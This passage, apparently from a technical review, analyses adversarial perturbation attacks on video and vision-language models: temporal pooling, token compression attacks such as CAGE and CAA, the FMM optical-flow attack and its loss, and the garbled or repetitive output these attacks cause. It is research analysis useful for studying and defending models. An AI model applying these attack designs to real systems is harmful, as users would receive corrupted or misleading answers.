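When all the shifts point in the same direction, c is 1 and the average moves by L. When their directions are unrelated, c is about 0 and the average moves by only L/√K, which is 0.35L for eight frames. Perturbing all eight frames in unrelated directions therefore moves the average slightly less than perturbing three of them in the same direction (0.375L).

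A little agreement between the frames' shifts increases the average shift more in longer videos. With 100 frames, unrelated shifts move the average by 0.10L, but an average cosine of 0.1 between shifts raises that to 0.33L. With eight frames, the same cosine raises it from 0.35L to 0.46L.

A perturbation's effect depends on the size of the averaged shift relative to the clean average. In a static scene, the clean features are nearly the same in every frame, so averaging preserves them while shrinking shifts that are unrelated across frames. In a scene that changes a lot, the clean features also partly cancel. If the average cosine between them is 0.5, the clean average over eight frames has 0.75 of the original length, so the unrelated shifts shrink less relative to it.

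An attack that optimises pooled features favours shifts that agree. If the loss L depends only on the average f̄, its gradient with respect to the features of frame i is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}=\frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar f},$$

which is the same vector for every frame. Each step therefore pushes all the frames' features in one direction, although the pixel changes that do this can differ from frame to frame. With a separate loss for each frame, every frame has its own gradient and its own random start, so the shifts can go different ways.

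I2V-MLLM's encoder loss has terms for both the per-frame averages and the averages over time. Huang and colleagues found that using both worked better than using either alone, which fits this account. But they did not measure whether the shifts agreed more, and the four models they attacked do not include Video-ChatGPT, the model that pools over time in this way.

Even Video-ChatGPT, which averages features over time at each position, only partly dilutes a perturbation because it also keeps one vector per frame. If an attacker perturbs one frame in 100, the average at each position shifts by a hundredth of the change in that frame's features there. The vector for the perturbed frame isn't mixed with any other frame.

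*VidDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives dilution over time as a reason why attacks designed for images fail on video language models. Its evidence comes from two older attacks that try to make a model generate very long text. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's answers on driving videos averaged 28.40 tokens when the video was clean, 31.00 under one of these attacks (Verbose Images), and 31.35 under random noise.

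This shows that the adapted attack failed, but not why. Tang and colleagues applied it across all the sampled frames, so missing frames can't explain the failure. They did not measure the features before and after averaging, or check whether the same perturbations worked on a single frame. Small changes spread over the whole frame can still affect a video model's output. I2V-MLLM uses them to make LLaVA-NeXT-Video give wrong answers, though this is an easier goal than that of the adapted attack.

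The VidDoS attack is white-box and pastes the same small square into the same place in every frame. In an ablation, Qwen3-VL generated an average of 172.6 tokens with a 96-by-96-pixel square and 2.0 with a bounded additive change, the same as with clean video. Tang and colleagues argue that a concentrated patch resists pooling. But the patch can also take any valid pixel value, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of concentration from that of a much larger permitted change.

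In the same ablation, reducing the input from 16 frames to eight raised the output from 172.6 to 371.4 tokens. Dilution doesn't explain this increase, because the patch was in every frame both times and the formula for m of K frames predicts the same average shift. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the patch when it has less other visual information.

### How many frames need a perturbation

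The clearest test of how the share of perturbed frames affects an attack is on Video-LLaMA, which reads eight frames. Huang and colleagues varied this share in the white-box FMM attack, which chooses frames by optical flow (an estimate of motion between frames). The last column below shows what the attack success rate (ASR) would be if it rose linearly from Video-LLaMA's noise floor of 20.74 percent to the final result.

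| Share of video frames perturbed, percent | Perturbed frames among the 8 read, average | ASR, percent | Straight line, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 23.12 | 28.1 |
| 30 | 2.67 | 28.45 | 35.2 |
| 50 | 4.02 | 34.31 | 42.5 |
| 70 | 5.87 | 41.02 | 52.6 |
| 90 | 7.36 | 58.37 | 60.7 |
| 100 | 8.00 | 64.14 | 64.1 |

With 1.35 perturbed frames, the attack success rate is only 2.4 points above the noise floor, so the attack may have had almost no effect. Each additional perturbed frame adds about 4 points up to 5.87 frames, and about 11 points after that. Two clean frames out of eight are apparently enough to answer many of these short questions, such as what a person is doing.

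The last row may exaggerate the curve. Its ASR is identical to the white-box result for Vanilla, the simplified attack without FMM's sparsity, so that row may come from a different attack. However, the steep rise begins before that row, between 70 and 90 percent.

FMM's weakness comes more from leaving some frames clean than from how it chooses which frames to perturb. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness to a mismatch between the frames FMM chooses and those Video-LLaMA samples, but choosing frames at random would give almost the same coverage. Perturbing a random 30 percent of a video would hit 2.4 of Video-LLaMA's eight frames on average, while FMM hit 2.67. At 70 percent, the figures are 5.6 and 5.87.

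These results measure coverage rather than averaging alone, because Video-LLaMA uses learned queries to combine frames, and these can give some frames more weight than others. The gap between the ASR and the straight line doesn't measure how much the features shrank, because a small shift might leave an answer unchanged while a slightly larger one might change it.

### Spreading perturbations to the frames in between

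I2V-MLLM optimises perturbations only for key frames, which make up 30 percent of the video, and then has to fill the frames in between. Huang and colleagues compared leaving those frames clean with three ways of filling them. Direct copying repeats each key frame's perturbation until the next key frame. Interpolation blends gradually from one key frame's perturbation to the next, and optical-flow warping moves the perturbation along with the estimated motion in the video. These are the ASRs on MSVD-QA with BLIP-2 as the surrogate, in percent:

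| Frames in between | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left clean | 37.69 | 23.34 | 23.67 | 45.89 | 32.65 |
| Optical-flow warping | 34.03 | 32.07 | 42.26 | 62.40 | 42.69 |
| Interpolation | 44.63 | 39.72 | 54.60 | 71.23 | 52.55 |
| Direct copying | 48.39 | 45.54 | 63.09 | 74.91 | 57.98 |

Copying adds 25 points on average, more than the 22-point gap between I2V and the full I2V-MLLM attack. Without copying, I2V-MLLM does slightly worse than I2V, which averages 35.80 percent but perturbs every frame.

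Huang and colleagues attribute the success of direct copying to the similarity of neighbouring frames. This is plausible, because when 30 percent of the frames are key frames, each perturbation has to cover only three or four frames. They also found that copying helped most at that percentage. With fewer key frames, each perturbation has to work on frames further from the one it was made for, while adding key frames leaves fewer clean frames to fill.

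They suggest that interpolation dilutes the perturbation, and a rough calculation is consistent with this. A frame one third of the way between two key frames gets two thirds of the first key frame's perturbation and one third of the second's. The blend stays at +16 where both perturbations are +16, but shrinks to about 5 in size where one is +16 and the other is −16. If the two patterns are unrelated and use the full budget everywhere, the blend's root-mean-square size is about 12, down from 16. The average ASR was 40.66 percent at a budget of 8 and 57.98 percent at 16, so 52.55 percent is about what this moderate weakening should produce.

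They attribute warping's weaker result to its added complexity and say it may distort the perturbation. Motion alone seems unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between warping and direct copying, because little moves within three or four frames, and warping leaves the perturbation unchanged where the estimated motion is zero. The warping step itself is probably responsible. Errors in the estimated motion could misplace the pattern, and moving it by a fraction of a pixel averages neighbouring values. If those values are +16 and −16, a half-pixel shift averages them to zero. Even a shift by whole pixels could weaken the attack, because the encoder divides every frame into the same grid of patches and the attack optimised the pattern for that grid.

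Copying one perturbation to every frame in a group ensures coverage but does little to make the shifts agree. If a model reads eight evenly spaced frames from a 300-frame clip, the frames are about 37 apart and come from eight different groups, each with its own perturbation, so any agreement between the eight has to come from the optimisation.

### Merging similar tokens

Averaging also happens within frames. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-Video shrinks its grid of visual tokens by average pooling, while LLaVA-OneVision and VideoLLaMA3 use 2 by 2 interpolation. If a model averages four neighbouring tokens, the formula above applies with K = 4, and shifts in unrelated directions are halved.

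Chat-UniVi instead merges similar tokens, so the perturbation can affect which tokens are merged. If a perturbed patch is still merged with nine clean ones, the merged token shifts by only a tenth as much as the patch did, but if perturbed patches are grouped only with each other, no clean patches dilute the perturbation.

Being unusual isn't enough for a perturbed token to form its own group, because Chat-UniVi picks cluster centres by multiplying each token's density by its distance to the nearest denser token. Suppose an ordinary token has a mean squared distance of 0.5 to its neighbours and is 0.7 away from the nearest denser token. Its density is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so its product is about 0.42. A perturbed token 3 away from all the others has a density of e^(−9) ≈ 0.00012 and a product of about 0.0004. This is too low for it to become a centre, so the model averages it into the nearest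 ordinary group.

The result is different when many tokens shift together. If they stay 0.7 apart from one another but move 3 away from everything else, the densest of them keeps a density of about 0.61. Multiplying that by the distance of 3 gives 1.8, which makes the token a strong candidate for a centre. Since the number of clusters is fixed, the new group also takes a cluster that clean content could have had. Consistent shifts therefore survive merging better, for much the same reason that they survive averaging.

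The comparison of propagation methods weakly suggests that something like this could happen in practice. When the frames between key frames stay clean, Chat-UniVi's ASR is still 37.69 percent, compared with 48.39 percent with direct copying. After subtracting each model's noise floor, the attack retains 73 percent of its direct-copying effect on Chat-UniVi, 46 percent on Video-LLaMA, and only about a fifth on VideoChat and LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

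Chat-UniVi groups similar frames into events before it merges patches, so perturbed frames may end up in their own events. A simpler explanation is that the frames Chat-UniVi reads may coincide with the evenly spaced key frames more often than the frames other models read. Huang and colleagues do not report how many perturbed frames each model read in this test. Recording that number, and which tokens Chat-UniVi merged, would distinguish the two explanations.

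### Dropping tokens with low attention

Methods that drop tokens score each one, usually by attention (the weight that other tokens place on it), and keep only the highest-scoring. Dropping can remove a perturbation completely if it affects only low-scoring tokens, such as those for a blank wall. But unlike averaging, it doesn't shrink the shifts in the tokens it keeps. It can even increase their influence, because attention weights must add up to 1. If the dropped tokens received 30 percent of the attention, the weights of the others rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

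The experiments from 2026 described below all use still images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report the most detailed one in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (2026). They ran VEAttack, the encoder attack by Mei and colleagues, on LLaVA with VisionZip, a method that keeps the tokens with the highest attention and merges some of the others into them. Across 100 images, the tokens that received the most attention under attack were also those whose features had changed the most. They conclude that compression acts as a "distortion concentrator" because it keeps the damaged tokens and discards cleaner ones.

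An ordinary attack is weaker because it also targets tokens that the model will drop. When LLaVA kept 16 tokens, attacking all 576 left its accuracy at 49.7 percent, while attacking only the 16 highest-ranked tokens lowered it to 44.4 percent. Targeting too few tokens also weakens the attack. When the model kept 192 tokens, attacking only the top 16 left accuracy at 60.4 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for attacking all of them.

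Since an attacker usually doesn't know how many tokens the victim keeps, the new attack, CAGE, weights each token by its chance of surviving. It maximises

$$\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,d_i}{\sum_i \pi_i},$$

where d_i is one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features of token i. The weight π_i is the probability that the token ranks high enough to survive if the number of tokens kept is equally likely to be anything from 16 to 192. The top 16 tokens have a weight of 1, a token near rank 104 has a weight of about a half, and those below the top 192 have a weight of 0. A second term raises the attention given to the tokens that the attack has changed most, so that the model is more likely to keep them.

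Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested both attacks with a small perturbation budget of 2 on three sets of questions about images. The table gives accuracy in percent. The 64-token rows are averages over five compression methods. The last column shows how often LLaVA answers correctly with no image.

| Questions | Tokens kept | Clean | VEAttack | CAGE | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 576 (all) | 60.3 | 42.3 | 39.4 | 21.7 |
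| GQA | 64 | 52.6 | 40.2 | 34.9 | 21.7 |
| TextVQA | 576 (all) | 57.5 | 34.7 | 26.5 | 10.3 |
| TextVQA | 64 | 53.4 | 31.1 | 18.9 | 10.3 |
| VQAv2 | 576 (all) | 74.5 | 55.8 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| VQAv2 | 64 | 69.8 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 44.3 |

Accuracy under attack and clean accuracy are both always lower with 64 tokens. To separate the effect of the attack from that of compression, Zhang, Liu and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. On VQAv2 under VEAttack, this ratio rises from 75 percent to 77 percent at 64 tokens and 82 percent at 16. The researchers warn against reading the rise as a gain in robustness, because VEAttack does not account for compression.

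The ratio also counts questions that LLaVA can answer without the image, which no perturbation should affect much. Subtracting the no-image accuracy from both numbers gives a better estimate. With 64 tokens instead of 576, the share of image-dependent accuracy that survives VEAttack rises from 53 to 60 percent on GQA, falls from 52 to 48 percent on TextVQA and stays at 38 percent on VQAv2. Compression therefore does not consistently weaken or strengthen an ordinary attack.

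Against CAGE, it lowers the surviving share on all three datasets, from 46 to 43 percent on GQA, from 34 to 20 percent on TextVQA and from 17 to 3 percent on VQAv2. TextVQA questions are about writing in the image, and a few tokens can hold the whole answer.

DivPrune, one of the five methods, keeps tokens that differ from one another. With 64 tokens on VQAv2, it had the highest accuracy under CAGE, at 48.3 percent against 43.0 to 45.2 for the others, although it might be expected to favour perturbed tokens. CAGE manipulates attention, which DivPrune doesn't use to choose tokens. An attack that made perturbed tokens look different from all the others might work better against it.

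The paper's main claim became more cautious between versions. The January 2026 abstract says that existing attacks can substantially overestimate the robustness of compressed models. The later ICML abstract says only that such attacks cannot fully disclose the models' weaknesses, which fits the ordinary attack's mixed results better.

A perturbation can also cause errors by making the model drop important tokens, without damaging the tokens themselves. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied methods that rank tokens inside the language model by the attention they receive from the question and drop the lowest-ranked ones. Adding random noise to images reduced accuracy more with compression than without it. Most of this loss disappeared when they forced the model to keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean image, so the noise reduced accuracy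 mainly by changing the ranking.

Random noise usually has a small effect, though. The extra damage from compression is the share of clean accuracy that survives without compression minus the share that survives with it. For noise, this gap averaged 2.36 percentage points at a budget of 32.

The white-box attack CAA exploits the unstable ranking to produce a much larger accuracy gap between the compressed and uncompressed model. It perturbs only the patches that the model ranks least important, raising their scores until they displace the useful ones. On POPE, a set of questions about objects in images, LLaVA's accuracy on clean images was 97.8 percent without compression and 88.4 percent when the model kept a fifth of its tokens. Under attack, those accuracies fell to 92.0 and 36.3 percent. The attack left the useful patches intact, but the compressed model dropped many of them before it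 answered.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also report that compression often weakens ordinary attacks, which would support the idea that it removes part of a perturbation, but the gaps printed in their table overstate the effect. For nine combinations of model and benchmark with FastV, a method that drops tokens at one early layer, the printed gaps average −22.4 points, but most of them don't match the accuracies printed beside them. Recalculated from those accuracies, the gaps average −5.6 points, so compression protects a little against these attacks. Most of the total comes from three of the nine cases.

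In the transfer test, the attacker adds a border around the image that takes up about 30 percent of its patches, and computes a pattern on one model to raise the border's importance in another. Qwen2.5-VL lost 53 percent of its clean accuracy on POPE to patterns computed on LLaVA when it kept a fifth of its tokens from the second layer on. An attacker can therefore disturb a model's token ranking without access to the model. But the border's pixels may change by up to 255, so this perturbation is not small like those in the video experiments.

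Other work from 2026 suggests that dropping tokens can either help or hinder an attack. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful content. It found that dropping tokens gave malicious content too much attention, and that restoring harmless background tokens reduced jailbreak success by up to 62 percent. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) mentions a defence that drops tokens that don't fit the rest of the image. The paper's own attack, which uses access to the encoder but not to the compression method, causes failures only under compression.

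Simple defences recover part of the loss. On VQAv2, with VisionZip and 64 tokens, Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised accuracy under CAGE from 43.0 to 48.4 percent by avoiding tokens whose attention changes under random noise. Choosing tokens partly at random raised it to 46.6 percent. They write that these defences substantially reduce clean accuracy, but in their table it falls by at most 1.5 points. An attack designed with these defences in mind would be a harder test.

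For video, the effect of a perturbation would depend on whether the model ranks tokens within each frame or across the whole clip. If each frame keeps the same number of tokens, a perturbed frame can't displace tokens from other frames. LLaMA-VID also limits each frame's share, to two tokens, though it uses a different kind of compression. If all frames share one token budget, a few perturbed frames could fill most of it, and the model might discard tokens from clean frames that would have kept the answer correct.

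### Learned queries and joined frames

A learned query, as in a Q-Former, also takes a weighted average, but the weights depend on the input. If a_i is the weight on token v_i, and a prime marks the perturbed version, a single attention step changes the result by

$$\sum_i a'_i\,(v'_i-v_i)+\sum_i (a'_i-a_i)\,v_i.$$

The first term is the averaged shift in the tokens. The second comes from the change in the weights and can alter the result even through clean tokens.

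Suppose a query gives eight frames equal weight and the attacker perturbs one. If the perturbation doesn't affect the weights, that frame counts for an eighth, as in ordinary averaging. But attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score, so a perturbation that raises the frame's score by 2 increases its weight to e²/(e² + 7), or 51 percent, while one that lowers the score by 2 reduces the weight to 2 percent. A real Q-Former has several layers and many queries, so the outcome is harder to predict.

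With 1.35 perturbed frames, FMM's ASR on Video-LLaMA stayed near the noise floor, so the test shows no sign that one perturbed frame dominates. When I2V-MLLM perturbed only the key frames, 30 percent of the video, it kept 46 percent of its full effect on Video-LLaMA after subtracting the noise floor, compared with 18 percent for FMM at the same share of frames. I2V-MLLM may have kept more of its effect because it targets the output of BLIP-2's Q-Former, which Video-LLaMA also contains. But it may instead damage each frame more, or perturb more of the frames that Video-LLaMA reads.

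Learned modules between the encoder and the language model do not necessarily repair what the encoder has lost. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), which introduced VT-Attack, tested various such modules on still images and found that they failed to restore the damaged content. The perturbed tokens lay far from the clean ones. These tests predate the attacks aimed at compression and do not measure how much a Q-Former weakens a perturbation.

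Joining adjacent frames is different again. If a model puts the features of two frames side by side and passes them through a linear layer, the joined token shifts by

$$A\,s_1+B\,s_2,$$

where A and B are the parts of the layer that apply to each frame. As with the temporal filters in video classifiers, opposite shifts cancel if the layer averages the two frames, and identical shifts cancel if it subtracts one from the other. A trained layer will usually do some of each, so an attacker can't rely on either identical or opposite shifts.

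Joining adjacent frames can also spread a perturbation. If an attacker perturbs every second frame that the model reads, half the frames are clean, but every joined token includes data from a perturbed frame, leaving no clean tokens. This may matter, given how well Video-LLaMA answered with two of its eight frames intact. The compression experiments above can't test this because a still image has no adjacent frame to join.

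## Optical-flow-guided attacks and garbled output

Optical flow is an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. In the FMM attack, Li and colleagues use it to choose which frames of a video to perturb. They compute the perturbation on a video language model, so FMM serves as a comparison for perturbations computed on image models. Its white-box results show how much damage an attacker can do with the victim model's own gradients, and its transfer results help show whether one video language model is a good surrogate for attacking another.

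### How the FMM attack works

The attack first ranks the frames by motion. A small network called LiteFlowNet estimates the optical flow between neighbouring frames. The attack then averages the size of the flow over each frame and selects the K frames with the highest averages. To perturb 20 percent of the 300-frame guitar clip, it would select 60 frames. Those frames might show the man strumming hard or the camera moving, because the average doesn't separate the two.

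The printed algorithm also normalises the flow before averaging it, without specifying how. If it scales each frame to its own maximum, the frames are no longer ranked by how much motion they contain. A frame in which a tenth of the picture moves by 20 pixels would average 0.1, lower than the 0.5 for a frame in which half the picture moves by one pixel.

Li and colleagues use CLIP similarity scores to justify selecting frames with larger optical flow. These frames resemble their neighbours less and match the answer text better, so the researchers regard them as the video's key frames.

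The attack then runs PGD on the selected frames to minimise

$$\lambda_1\sum_i\lVert m_i\delta_i\rVert_2-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(V),f(V+m\delta)\big)-\lambda_3\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(q,V),h(q,V+m\delta)\big).$$

Here m_i is 1 if frame i is selected and 0 otherwise, f gives the video features, and h gives the language model's final hidden state for question q. MSE is the mean squared difference. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the other two push the features and the hidden state away from their clean values. The weights are 2, 1 and 3.

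The attacker doesn't need the correct answer, because the attack moves the model away from its own response to the clean video. But the last term depends on the question, so the attack optimises each perturbation for a particular video and question.

The squared difference also increases when a feature vector changes only in length, which the cosine losses in I2V and I2V-MLLM do not measure. For example, turning a clean feature vector (3, 4) into (−3, −4) and stretching it to (9, 12) both give a mean squared difference of 50, but the stretched vector still has a cosine similarity of 1 with the clean one. FMM can therefore push features far outside their normal range without changing their direction. This might make garbled output more likely, though Li and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of loss.

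### White-box results

Li and colleagues attacked Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, each with the perturbation computed on the model itself and applied to every frame. As controls they used random noise, all-black videos and all-white videos. These are the accuracies in percent, with GPT-3.5 as the judge:

| Video | Video-ChatGPT, ActivityNet-200 | Video-ChatGPT, MSVD-QA | VideoChat, ActivityNet-200 | VideoChat, MSVD-QA |
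|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 62 | 35 | 70 |
| Random noise | 45 | 58 | 47 | 64 |
| All black | 30 | 46 | 16 | 38 |
| All white | 31 | 48 | 18 | 44 |
| FMM | 20 | 36 | 6 | 12 |

FMM does more damage than every control in all four tests. On Video-ChatGPT, FMM and the noise both change pixel values by 8 on average, so the comparison is fair. On VideoChat, FMM changes them by only 2 on average, a quarter as much as the noise, and still does far more damage than the noise does.

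Accuracy on the all-black and all-white videos indicates how many questions a model can answer without seeing anything. Both models do worse than that under FMM, so the attack does more than hide the video. A model that sees only a black screen can still guess correctly that a man is walking or playing, but one that describes something false or prints nonsense gets those questions wrong too. The gap is large for VideoChat on MSVD-QA but smaller in some other cases. With GPT-4 as the judge, Video-ChatGPT's accuracy on ActivityNet-200 is 17 percent on black videos and 13 percent under FMM.

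Some of these figures are noisy. VideoChat's accuracy on ActivityNet-200 rose by 12 points when Li and colleagues added random noise, which contains no information about the answers. They do not state the size of their MSVD-QA test set, but all 40 accuracies and scores they print for it are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 questions. If there were 50, VideoChat went from 35 correct answers to 6, and Video-ChatGPT from 31 to 18. Both drops are too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points mean little.

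The metrics that compare wording are even less reliable. VideoChat's CIDEr score on MSVD-QA, where higher is better, was 0.12 on clean videos, 0.26 under FMM and 0.42 on blank white videos.

Li and colleagues also tested the two feature losses separately on Video-ChatGPT, using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. The score fell from 0.48 on clean videos to 0.43 with the video loss alone, 0.32 with the language-model loss alone and 0.16 with both. In the main experiment, which used the same dataset and weights, ROUGE-L was 0.37.

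The results for different loss weights show similar jumps. Weighting the two losses 1:2 or 2:1 lowered ROUGE-L to about 0.22, but with equal weights it was 0.48, no lower than on clean video. There is no obvious reason why equal weights should fail when the ratios on either side work. The test may have used few videos, or the optimisation results may vary considerably between runs.

### Whether choosing frames by motion helps

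To test the selection rule, Li and colleagues compared high-flow frames with a run of consecutive frames and with randomly chosen frames. GPT-3.5 rated Video-ChatGPT's answers on ActivityNet-200 from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.20 on clean videos and 3.10 with random noise on every frame.

| Frames perturbed, percent | Consecutive | Random | Highest flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
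| 40 | 2.64 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| 60 | 2.45 | 2.24 | 2.22 |
| 80 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

Choosing by flow gives the lowest score in every row, but the score is only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than with random choice. Harmless noise changed the score by 0.10. With GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage over random choice is 0.01 to 0.04.

Any benefit from flow is small and doesn't show up in how correct the answers are, although Li and colleagues write that flow consistently outperforms the other two methods. When 20 percent of the frames are perturbed, flow does clearly better on one of their measures, the CLIP similarity between the model's answer and the reference. The similarity falls to 0.73 with high-flow frames but stays at 0.78, as on clean video, with random frames. By ROUGE-L, however, random choice does better at both 20 and 80 percent.

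Temporal pooling offers a simple explanation. Video-ChatGPT averages over its frames, so a frame full of motion has the same weight as a still one. The number of perturbed frames should therefore matter more than which frames are chosen, unless the features of some frames are easier to shift. The scores fit this explanation. Perturbing every frame lowers the score by 1.56 points, and perturbing 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of them by flow produces 29, 37, 63 and 77 percent of that drop. On Video-LLaMA, by contrast, most of the damage came only when nearly all the frames were perturbed. Selection by flow might help more against a model that picks frames at scene changes, but Li and colleagues did not attack such a model.

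In the introduction and conclusion of *FMM-Attack*, Li and colleagues describe the attack as effective when it perturbs less than 20 percent of the frames. The sparsest setting in their tables is exactly 20 percent, where the GPT-3.5 score drops from 3.20 to 2.75. This drop is meaningful but much smaller than those in the main results, which come from perturbing every frame.

### Garbled output

Some of the answers under FMM are not wrong descriptions but nonsense. Video-ChatGPT, for instance, printed "6.6.6.6.6.6.6" in response to a perturbed video. Garbled output of this kind is one of several ways in which a model can fail. Asked what the man with the guitar is doing, it might also

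- answer fluently but wrongly, for example that he is holding a fish;
- refuse to answer the question;
- reply that it's not clear what he is doing.

These outputs all count as wrong in an accuracy score, but a user would easily recognize a row of sixes as an error and could believe the fish.

Small perturbations can cause fluent errors that are just as far from what the image shows. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) describes image perturbations designed to make a model's computation numerically unstable. One model captioned a clean photograph as a small bathroom with a sink, mirror and trash bin. After the perturbation, it produced a grammatical sentence about a dog in a room covered in distorted McDonald's logos.

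Li and colleagues use the term "garbled" more loosely. Their examples of garbled responses from VideoChat include replies that begin "It's not clear...". Such a reply is meaningful, and it may be the most honest answer when a picture's features are badly damaged. They define the garble rate as the percentage of responses that are garbled, but give no rule for deciding which ones are. Counting these replies as garbled would raise the rate.

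FMM caused garbled output, but noise, black videos and white videos did not, so a missing picture isn't enough to cause garbling.

They also found that the video-feature loss garbles more answers than the loss on the language model's hidden state. This is hard to reconcile with the ROUGE-L scores above. A row of sixes shares no words with the reference, so if the video loss had garbled half of all the answers, ROUGE-L should have dropped by about half. It fell by only a tenth, and BLEU, which counts shared short word sequences, fell by 3 percent. Either garbling was rare, or it mostly affected answers that already scored badly, or the rate covers only the videos on which the attack succeeded. The text describes the analysis as covering successful attacks, which supports the last explanation. If so, the video loss would succeed less often than the language-model loss, but a larger share of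 its successful attacks would produce garbled answers.

### From video features to nonsense

Li and colleagues explain garbling by how changes pass between the two parts of the model. When they attacked the video features, the videos that led to garbled answers formed a separate cluster when plotted by either their video features or the language model's features. When they attacked the language model's features instead, the garbled cases barely clustered in those features and did not cluster at all in the video features. They call this "asymmetric transmission" and take it as a sign that the model aligns video and language poorly.

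Part of this asymmetry follows from the model's design. The video features are an input to the language model, and nothing flows back from the language model to change them. An attack on the hidden state has to go through the pixels and the video features, so it must change both. In the plots, these changes don't form a common pattern. The loss doesn't favor one, because it pushes each hidden state away from its own clean value in whatever direction works.

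The cluster in the language model could be a result of the garbling rather than its cause. Answers that all repeat the same few characters would probably have similar hidden states, whatever started the repetition. If the plotted states come from the answer itself, they are consistent with both explanations.

A first test would be to measure how much the perturbation changes the model's internal features at each stage. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) does this for image-input models, using 500 pairs of clean and perturbed images where the attack changed the answer. The visual tokens changed by 5.7 percent of their length on average, and the hidden states of the text tokens deep in the language model by 2.6 percent. For FMM, the same measurements could be compared across videos that led to garbled answers, fluent wrong answers and correct answers. If unusually large changes in the video features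 cause garbling, those changes should be larger in the garbled group before the model generates its first word.

A stronger test would shift the clean video features by the same distance as FMM does, but in random directions. If the model still produced nonsense, distance from normal features would be enough to explain it. If it didn't, the direction chosen by the attack would matter. Researchers could also block the model from repeating itself. If it then answered correctly, that would mean the visual information had survived and only the text generation had failed.

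Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, ran an intervention of this type on image-input models. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running sum called the residual stream. The researchers recorded these additions during repetitive output, compared them from one repetition to the next, and used the differences to select a layer and a set of coordinates in the stream. Scaling down those coordinates reduced the share of outputs with repetitive loops. The selected layers were shallow, whereas earlier studies had located repetition in the middle and late layers.

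The intervention worked well against RECITE, an attack that perturbs images to cause repetition. It cut loop rates from 100 to 0 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 88 to 8 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 92 to 16 percent on InstructBLIP. It was often less effective against text triggers. On InstructBLIP, for example, 56 and 60 percent of outputs still looped under two text attacks. Average accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about half a point.

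All the loop rates are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests 25 samples per test. Stopping a loop by intervening at an early layer doesn't prove that the loop starts there, since all later layers depend on that one. But the experiment goes further than cluster plots because it tests how changing the internal state affects the text. Applying it to FMM would show whether garbled answers from perturbed videos depend on the same early layers.

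### Repetition without a perturbation

Later work has found that video language models often repeat themselves on ordinary videos, so the rate of garbled output under attack should be compared with the rate on unperturbed videos. *VideoSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 10,000 videos. It counted an output as repetitive if any sequence of five tokens occurred more than once, and always used the model's most likely next token to avoid random sampling.

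With 8 frames, the repetition rate on unperturbed videos ranged from 3 percent for LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 to 91 percent for ShareGPT4Video. Among newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B had rates of 8 to 13 percent, depending on the number of frames, and Molmo2-8B had rates of 65 to 72 percent.

This is a much looser definition than garbling, because a sensible description can use the same five-token phrase twice. Cao and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the text repeats:

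$$\text{Rep-}n = 1-\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-token sequences}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-token sequences}}.$$

An output of 100 tokens that alternates between "6" and a full stop has a single-token repetition score of 1 − 2/100 = 0.98. The average scores on clean videos range from about 0.32 to 0.58, partly because normal prose repeats words like "the". A cut-off on this score would separate such garbled output from a slightly repetitive description, and could replace the undefined garble rate in *FMM-Attack*.

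How often a model repeats itself seems to depend heavily on its training. LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 repeated itself on 3 percent of videos at 8 frames, while the version trained only on video, with the same language model, did so on 63 percent. Cao and colleagues link the repetition to the captions in the training data, where phrases like "continues to" are common.

They also increased repetition without changing any pixel values. Adding, deleting, replacing or reordering frames raised the repetition rates of most models, and an attacker who tried such changes could make a normal output repetitive in up to 98 percent of cases, with tens of queries. The effect grew as the changes further disrupted the similarity between neighbouring frames. FMM could have the same side effect when it perturbs some frames and leaves their neighbours clean. Measuring Rep-n at each level of frame coverage would test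 this. However, Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat are not among the ten models, so their normal repetition rates are unknown.

FMM's loss does not target repetition, so its garbled output is a by-product, but other attacks produce repetition on purpose. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) shows examples of perturbed images that make InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 give long, repetitive answers. Tang and colleagues paste a visible patch into videos, optimised to push the model's output towards a repetitive target text and make the token that ends the answer less likely. With this patch, Qwen3-VL's answers stayed between 487 and 512 tokens, where 512 was the limit, even when the researchers made word choice much more random.

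### The conflict over transfer

Li and colleagues also tested transfer by computing FMM perturbations on Video-ChatGPT and giving the perturbed videos to VideoChat. VideoChat's accuracy on ActivityNet-200 fell from 35 to 8 percent. The white-box attack had lowered it to 6 percent, so the transferred perturbations kept 93 percent of the effect. Some of VideoChat's answers were also garbled.

Huang and colleagues found almost no transfer. They computed FMM perturbations on three other models, and VideoChat's accuracy changed by between −0.04 and +0.79 points across two datasets. The experiments differ in nearly every respect:

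| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
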